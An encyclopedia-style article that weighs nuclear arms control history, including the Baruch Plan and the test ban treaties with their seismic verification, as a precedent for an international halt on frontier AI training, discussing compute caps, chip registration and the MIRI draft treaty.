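# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for an international halt on frontier AI

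## How the nuclear record is used to argue that an AI halt is possible

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements through which states have limited the testing, number, type and spread of nuclear weapons since the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union made many of them while each kept missiles aimed at the other. People who want an international halt on the most advanced artificial intelligence cite these agreements as evidence that a similar one is possible or would work. They argue that hostile powers limited a technology that both thought vital to their survival, so hostile powers can do it again.

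SALT I, the first agreement to limit the US and Soviet arsenals themselves, came in May 1972 after talks that began in November 1969, according to the US news site Common Dreams. The last such agreement, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that nothing has replaced it. The table lists the most commonly cited cases, including one failed proposal.

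| Year | Agreement | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (proposal only) | International control of atomic energy and no national nuclear weapons; the Soviet Union rejected it |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Agency that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
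| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Five nuclear powers keep their weapons for now; other members forgo them and get access to civilian nuclear technology |
| 1972 | SALT I | Freeze on the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Two missile-defence sites per side, later one |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Cap of 150 kilotons on underground tests |
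| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| 1991 | START I | At most 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers per side |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions at all; never in force |
| 2010 | New START | Lower limits on deployed warheads; expired in 2026 |

### Frontier AI and the chips it needs

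Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Such a model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of internal numbers called parameters. Computers set these numbers in a training run, in which they feed the network enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the parameters so that the outputs improve. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. Using a finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged and takes only a tiny fraction of that arithmetic for each answer.

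Training a frontier AI model takes so many operations that it requires large numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that is commonly used as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second. One H100 at full speed would need some 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand running at half speed would need a little over three weeks.

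The chips also need very fast connections to one another. Typically, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, then exchanges parameter updates with all the other groups at every step. Developers therefore train frontier models in large data centres. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, noted in a talk that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a site with 50,000 H100s uses as much power as a medium-sized or large town.

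The technical case for the nuclear comparison rests on how few companies can make the chips used to train frontier AI. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, likens the industrial process behind advanced AI to the large and mostly traceable one behind nuclear weapons, and concludes that governments could monitor and enforce a ban. This argument depends on frontier training requiring specialized hardware, since inspectors would have little to check if a laptop were enough.

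### What a halt would stop

A halt here is an agreed stop to making AI more capable, though existing systems could keep running. Advocates want a halt mainly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals, and that one that did not could kill everyone.

Calls for a halt differ in what they would stop and for how long. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants an open-ended ban on general models beyond GPT-4's level, which it puts at 10^25 FLOP or 10^12 parameters. The ban would last until developers can guarantee safety and the public has democratic control.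 A narrower Future of Life Institute statement, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, quotes this demand in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, and argues for braking early. The most detailed proposal for doing so is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that he and his MIRI colleagues published in November 2025. It would forbid every member state from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that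 "materially advance" towards it.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23. The 10^24 ceiling is deliberately lower than current practice. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. The drafters want a margin of safety because they do not know where the danger starts, and they describe all their figures as guesses that need further study.

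A second set of rules covers hardware. Within 120 days each country would have to find every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, register it, and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own. The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. Running at about the highest efficiency one can realistically expect, an unregistered cluster just under the limit could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

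Models improve through both more computation and better methods. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap on computation limits capability less as research continues. The draft therefore also restricts research on training general-purpose models far more efficiently, spreading a training run over many sites, and making more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say they see no way to avoid it.

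Existing models would stay in use. This concession depends on a 2025 judgement that no model yet trained could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If one could, the drafters say, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would be much more invasive. That judgement needs checking again, because Miotti reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release over its ability to carry out cyberattacks. That ability is far short of being able to cause human extinction, but the line between safe use and dangerous training is harder to draw now than when the draft appeared.

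The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which might take decades. Members could use export controls and sanctions against states that defied the halt and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The drafters acknowledge the drawbacks that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

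An earlier version accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they offer it as a starting point by people who are not policy experts. The two versions set nearly the same limits but create different institutions. The book's web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, creates a global agency with a vote for every member state and a council of fifteen. The November text gives control to a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. The drafters thus moved from a model like the IAEA towards one like the US–Soviet missile treaties, in which the two powers checked each other, and this choice of nuclear precedent changes who would control a halt.

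### Three claims that a precedent can support

A past treaty can be evidence that rivals can agree at all, that a particular mechanism can work in practice, or that an agreement will last. These claims need different evidence, and people who cite the nuclear treaties do not always say which one they mean.

Nearly all the advocates start with the claim that rivals can agree, which is the easiest to establish. The Future of Life Institute says in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) that the NPT and the IAEA date from the height of the Cold War, and it calls success in limiting AI "neither impossible nor unprecedented". ControlAI writes in *Cold War to Code War* (2024) that SALT showed "even bitter rivals could find ways to cooperate". Miotti's reply to those who see no appetite for cooperation in Washington is that "the same was said about nuclear nonproliferation". Scher,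 the most careful of them, uses the treaties to counter the reaction that regulating AI development is "totally crazy". He wants his audience to conclude that the measures he proposes "have been done before to some extent", but warns against concluding that such a treaty would be normal or easy.

The argument works against the claim that great powers never restrain a strategic technology, because one signed treaty is enough to refute it. But a critic who thinks a halt is merely very unlikely can accept every row of the table, and may add that most of the agreements listed limited weapons that both sides already had in the thousands. The Baruch Plan is the entry most like a halt before the race begins. ControlAI discusses it at some length and concludes from its rejection that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve everyone.

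The claim that a mechanism can operate rests on more detailed evidence, most of it from the MIRI draft, which cites precedents for its articles. MIRI's *Summary* does the same more briefly. For a numerical cap on training, the draft cites the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. For the register of chip clusters, it cites START I, under which the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic arms and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. For monitoring at chip factories, it cites the inspectors stationed outside missile plants under the INF Treaty. For cameras and sensors in data centres, it cites the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

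Such parallels are more useful than a general appeal to the Cold War because a reader can check, for each one, whether chips resemble missiles or uranium in the respect that made the mechanism work. Some are weak. Scher's precedent for the ban on research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear ideas count as secret from the moment someone has them. He adds that the main legal challenge never got beyond a district court, so nobody knows whether the rule is constitutional. He also calls checking another country's compliance with a research ban one of the "big question marks" in his plan.

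Several advocates suggest that nuclear restraint has held. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write under the heading "This method has worked before" that humanity has managed proliferation fairly well for eighty years. They count the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* credits the NPT and related agreements with having "avoided nuclear war for many decades". Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945.

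The nuclear record is weakest as evidence that treaties kept the peace, partly because other factors also helped prevent nuclear war. ControlAI attributes the long peace largely to mutually assured destruction, the knowledge on each side that an attack would bring annihilation in return, and it lists the occasions in 1962, 1983 and 1995 when even this deterrent nearly failed. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary who also wants superintelligence banned, partly credits luck in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He sees the nuclear age mostly as a warning, because he doubts that the same luck would last with a technology beyond human control.

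A halt on AI would have to meet a much stricter standard than the one usually applied to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the NPT opened for signature or outside its rules, but many people still consider the treaty a success because the number of nuclear-armed states has not grown to thirty. Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that a breakout to superintelligence, a dash to build it before others can intervene, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard, the NPT failed several times. They acknowledge that precedent demonstrates that their plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and their reasons for expecting it to be effective mostly concern AI itself.

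The main one of those reasons is self-interest. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no motive to cheat. If the premise is right, a halt could be more stable than any nuclear treaty. But governments would have to believe it, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of death might well take the gamble. The history of arms control cannot show how leaders would judge those odds.

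Critics accept that the nuclear treaties exist but deny that they carry over to AI. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that companies never sold nuclear weapons for profit, while a treaty on AI would constrain a product with uses from coding to drug discovery. It adds that anyone can grasp a bomb that destroys a city, while the danger from superintelligence is abstract and impossible to demonstrate until it is too late. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, finds some of the nuclear lessons useful but argues that AI is far easier to copy than a bomb once someone has paid for the initial innovation. Shaw and colleagues, who specialise in arms control, observe that AI may matter most through the systems it changes, which leaves a treaty without objects to count or ban. *The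 Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, bases its case against a pause mainly on the objection that Washington and Beijing would each have to slow down without being able to confirm that the other had done the same.

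## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a proposal to stop before the race began

In June 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the United States offered to give up its own and put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international authority. This offer, the Baruch Plan, is the nuclear case closest in timing to a halt on superintelligence, because the later agreements all came after at least two countries had the bomb. The match is imperfect, since the United States had already built and used the bomb, whereas nobody has a superintelligence.

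Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the following month. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. They delivered their plan in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

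### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The consultants considered and rejected a plan to ban bombs, leave nuclear energy in national hands and send inspectors to check. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out their reasons. Making reactor fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to follow the material from mine to finished product and judge the intention behind each operation. This would take many inspectors, each as expert as the people they watched, and good scientists would not want to do police work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, also warned that a ban backed only by good faith and policing would "stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions", because each country would suspect the others.

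The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which the Baruch Plan was based, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run the refineries and the reactors that made plutonium, one of the two materials for a bomb. The authority would also do weapons research, so that no government could overtake it. Countries could run safer activities, such as power stations, under licence. A country that ran its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it meant to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to judge its intentions.

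The consultants did not promise complete security. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would hold most of them if the system collapsed. They estimated that a government that seized the plants on its soil would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and that other countries could go to war in the meantime. Their weakest assumption was that power stations could run on "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Nobody has made this work reliably.

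MIRI's draft treaty on AI resembles the consultants' rule on mines in that an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s would be a violation regardless of what its owner ran on it. But the draft leaves the chips with their owners and relies on inspection, an arrangement the consultants thought would fail. Their judgement did not settle the question, since the IAEA, created in 1957, later began inspecting nationally owned nuclear sites. Still, their rejection of inspection as the main safeguard matters when the 1946 plan is cited as a model for AI.

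### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. After mining companies objected to international ownership, he left mining in national and private hands under the Authority's supervision. His main addition was a demand that punishment for violators be guaranteed, with no permanent member of the UN Security Council able to veto it. The consultants had not addressed enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. Baruch thought the warning time might be as short as three months, too little for a debate.

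Baruch presented the plan on 14 June, saying "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposal that reversed the order of the plan's steps.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
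| Inspection | Limited, since the Authority runs the plants | Free access for the Authority's staff | Vague at first; later, periodic visits to declared sites |
| Punishment | Not addressed | Certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Destroyed once controls work | Destroyed within three months, before controls exist |

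The deadlock was mostly about whether international controls or American disarmament would come first. Either order left one side exposed until the other did its part. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it, but neither man ever said when that would be.

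The American plan looked just as bad to the Soviet Union. Its first step was a survey of the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium ore, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away after the survey having given up very little.

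In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council could still block it. The talks went on for almost three more years, and at one point the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and in November the General Assembly suspended the negotiations.

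### Competing explanations of the failure

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was going to build the bomb whatever anyone offered. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Cables from Stalin's archive, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position later shifted somewhat. In November 1946 Stalin let his foreign minister, Molotov, add "special inspection bodies" to it. But Molotov proposed this because the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, and Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, which also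 supports the next explanation.

One explanation for the plan's failure is that the United States was reluctant to give up its monopoly. Truman's letter supports this, as does the atomic test that the United States held at Bikini less than a month after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, as was Moscow. American officials also thought they had time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviets to need about 20 years to build a bomb, while the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant correctly estimated three to four. Wu suspects that the longer estimates encouraged Washington to think it could get control on its own terms. The United States never offered to begin by halting its own bomb production, so nobody can know how Stalin would have responded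 to such an offer.

Soviet delegates objected most openly on grounds of sovereignty. Gromyko said that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty, and that international ownership would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal life. Americans felt much the same about their own forces. During the drafting of the UN Charter, Washington had insisted on a veto because it would not let others order American troops into action. The quarrel over Baruch's veto clause probably mattered less than the time spent on it suggests because, as Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Moscow's more practical worry was that the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected that any international authority would in practice be American.

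Even a fairer offer might have failed, because both governments had secrets to protect. The Soviet Union was hiding how weak the war had left it, and inspectors who found its nuclear sites would also have found targets for an attack. The Soviet fear of attack had some basis, since several American generals favoured a preventive strike while only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States was hiding how few bombs it had. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196, when there were about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their existence.

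Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved the plan. They think better policymaking would not have been enough either. Only large changes might have made a difference, such as Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two powers, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their verdict seems right on the present evidence, and the date of Stalin's decision is the strongest evidence for it.

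### Lessons that writers on AI have drawn

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argue in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global body essentially repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They add that private companies lead in AI, that software is harder to count than warheads, and that AI moves too fast for decades of negotiation. They still want the American and Chinese leaders to begin talks on AI arms control, leading eventually to an agency like the IAEA.

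Kissinger and Allison's argument from sovereignty is weaker than it seems. Baruch replied to the Soviets that every treaty takes away some sovereignty and that countries sign anyway when it suits them. The agency Kissinger and Allison want would also take away some, so the dispute is over how much. Their examples are the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which each built a bomb after another country already had one. These cases don't show what rivals do when neither has a weapon and both could stop before building it.

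ControlAI also blames sovereignty but is more hopeful. It suggests starting with modest steps that build trust, such as shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems, and then returning to an ambitious international body. Its model for the first stage is the 1972 SALT agreements. This advice makes sense for limiting an arms race already under way but is harder to apply to a halt, because by 1972 the two sides had spent more than twenty years building the arsenals that the Baruch Plan was meant to prevent. ControlAI also describes giving up control of a technology as "largely symbolic", but neither Truman nor Stalin saw it that way.

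Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. The later nuclear record supports this to the extent that countries did agree to partial measures. But those measures did not stop France or China from getting the bomb, and a halt on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception.

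Zaidi and Dafoe find it encouraging that a proposal which would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from some hard-headed officials as well as idealists. They attribute this partly to the recent war and the sight of two destroyed cities. Advocates of an AI halt have no comparable events to point to. Much of the support in 1946 also vanished once the Soviets refused the American terms.

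### Whether the failure counts against a halt

The Baruch Plan's failure may discredit only a bargain in which the weaker party stops work and admits inspectors while the leader keeps its weapons. A halt on AI could avoid much of that problem, because neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence to keep while the other stops work. Both could stop large training runs on the same day and declare their chips by the same deadline, as the MIRI draft proposes. Some imbalance would remain because existing models would stay in use. If the United States were ahead when the halt began, it would stay ahead, and China would give up its chance to catch up. That is still probably easier to accept than having no bomb while a rival has several.

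However, the evidence only partly supports the narrow reading. Stalin decided to build a bomb before he had seen any terms, and he had reasons for opposing foreign inspectors on Soviet soil that would have remained even if the United States had disarmed. Equal terms would have dealt with only one of several obstacles. A halt that needs inspectors in data centres will face the same resistance from any government that fears what the inspectors might learn.

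The cases differ most in what the leaders feared. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade or so ahead and expected to keep their lead. Each government saw the bomb as dangerous mainly in the other's hands. Advocates of a halt are counting on leaders to believe that a superintelligence would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. The failure of 1946 would be weak evidence against a deal if leaders came to believe this, but it is strong evidence if they go on seeing AI mainly as a way to get ahead of a rival. In that case, a country that overrates its lead, as Groves overrated America's, will have little reason to offer equal terms.

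## The nuclear test bans of 1963 to 1996

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments looked for something smaller to limit than the whole nuclear industry, and they first succeeded with testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions but has never taken effect. Like a large AI training run, a nuclear test is a step in development that other countries may be able to detect and measure. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this similarity when it cites the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for its cap on training.

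### Fallout, a moratorium and the Cuban crisis

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll. The yield was more than twice what its designers expected, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat. Twenty-three of the crew got radiation sickness, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, and one of them died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth, which gave voters far from any test site a personal reason to want the tests stopped.

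Formal talks between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three stopped testing within days. The moratorium was based on separate declarations, with no treaty or inspectors. During the talks, new American data suggested that more earthquakes resembled underground explosions than experts had assumed, and American physicists calculated that a bomb set off in a large cavity would produce a much weaker signal. Each finding led the United States to want more inspection than the Soviet Union would accept. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

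The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so within two days. It carried out 59 tests in the last four months of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion and above-ground tests the next spring. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

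Voluntary pauses on AI, such as the one the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for in 2023, have the same weakness, because whoever prepares during the pause can restart ahead of the others. Preparation is also harder to recognise in AI than it was at a test site, since a company would buy chips and design its next training run anyway.

After the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962, both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted an agreement. The main obstacle to a full ban was on-site inspection. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the source of unexplained tremors, while Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. In December 1962 he offered two or three visits a year, believing American negotiators had hinted this would be enough. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten and would go no lower than seven, partly because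 Kennedy doubted the Senate would accept fewer. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three and felt cheated. Even seven visits would have covered only a small share of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year.

The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. In Moscow in July 1963, the three governments took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each could monitor those places from outside the others' territory, for example by flying aircraft that collected radioactive debris, so the treaty needed no inspectors or agency. They signed it on 5 August, and it took effect in October.

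### What the 1963 treaty stopped

No country tested above ground in 1963 before the treaty, so the end of 1962 is a convenient dividing line. Published counts differ by a few tests, mostly for the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Country | Atmosphere, water or space, to end of 1962 | Same, since | Underground, to end of 1962 | Same, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | about 85 | about 730 |
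| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | about 495 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 2 | 158 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan, North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 459 | 69 | about 90 | about 1,440 |

The treaty largely worked as a measure against fallout. The three original signatories never tested above ground again. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but there was far less atmospheric testing overall than in the years before the treaty.

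The 1963 treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The Office of Technology Assessment found no decline in the amount of testing after either the 1963 or the 1974 treaty, and noted that designers kept developing new warheads and bombs. The concessions made to secure ratification in the United States help to explain this. The American military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the government ran a vigorous underground testing programme, kept its weapons laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Public pressure also eased once the fallout stopped, because the remaining tests did not contaminate milk with strontium.

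The 1963 treaty banned only tests that the parties could detect. This made agreement possible, but it let weapons designers continue their work through the tests that were hardest to detect. An AI treaty built the same way would ban very large training runs, which need big data centres, but allow small runs and research into better methods. Developers would then put more effort into these, much as weapons designers moved their tests underground. Scher and colleagues depart from the 1963 approach by proposing to restrict research as well, and to check compliance through means such as interviews and whistleblowers.

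### Measuring 150 kilotons from abroad

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons. That was more than ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb and far above the smallest explosion that foreign instruments could detect. The cap made it harder to develop large new warheads but allowed most other work to continue. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civil engineering. The US Senate did not consent to either treaty until 1990, though both governments said they would keep to the limit.

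Checking the cap meant working out the size of an explosion from the shaking it caused thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out compression waves, called P waves, which seismometers record. Analysts took the height of the wave, *A*, in billionths of a metre and its period, *T*, in seconds, and calculated a magnitude:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + a correction for distance

They averaged the results from many stations and then converted magnitude into yield, *Y*, the energy of the explosion in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

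*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + a correction for the test site

The constants *a* and *b* came from explosions whose yields American analysts knew, mostly American tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The last correction is necessary because rock differs from place to place. Nevada is geologically young, and the unusually hot rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well (Evernden and Marsh, *Physics Today*, 1987). An explosion of a given size therefore looked larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

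The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithm, so an error in *m* multiplies the estimated yield. The official American constants were secret, but published estimates of *b* are around 0.8. With that value, an uncorrected error of 0.35 multiplies the yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit would appear to be about 400 kilotons. An analyst who corrected by 0.2 when the right correction was 0.35 would still estimate about 230 kilotons.

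American officials raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated, and critics considered the changes political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow, so that tests previously estimated at 300 kilotons counted as legal. Within a year, it said, Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation" of the treaty.

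The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, citing evidence for the correction that did not depend on anyone's view of Soviet honesty. Heat flow measurements showed that the rock under the western United States was hot. Seismic waves that travel near the surface, and so mostly miss the hot rock, did not show the same gap between the two sites. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above 150 kilotons if analysts used a lower correction, and about as many American tests exceeded the limit when measured in the same way. Some estimates above the limit are unavoidable, since about half of all tests carried out exactly at the limit will measure above it. One set of calculations, which combined P waves with surface waves where possible, put the average yield of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 149.7 kilotons.

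The critics also argued that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. The office thought the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site. It also reported the argument that a cheating government would hardly have invited Americans to calibrate the site, since calibration would expose past tests as well as future ones. Neither point proves compliance, but together with the statistics they make it a much more likely explanation than cheating.

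The two countries eventually settled the matter by cooperating. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near the Soviet test site. In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its explosions from close by. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1990 the governments agreed on stronger verification rules and brought the treaty into force, sixteen years after signing it.

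### The comprehensive ban and its condition in 2026

Seismology was never precise enough to verify a ban on every explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that outsiders could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Below that, a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. This technique, called decoupling, could weaken the slower seismic waves by a factor of 70. Most experts thought that with many stations inside the Soviet Union, monitors could detect and identify tests down to about 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, nobody could be sure of telling a muffled bomb from a mining blast or a small earthquake. Whether a complete ban was verifiable enough was therefore a political question. A government could reasonably accept one if it thought that tests too small to detect would not matter much.

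Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed to conduct final tests first. France tested six more times between September 1995 and January 1996, and China held its last announced test in July 1996. An AI halt with a set start date would create a similar temptation to finish one more large training run before the deadline.

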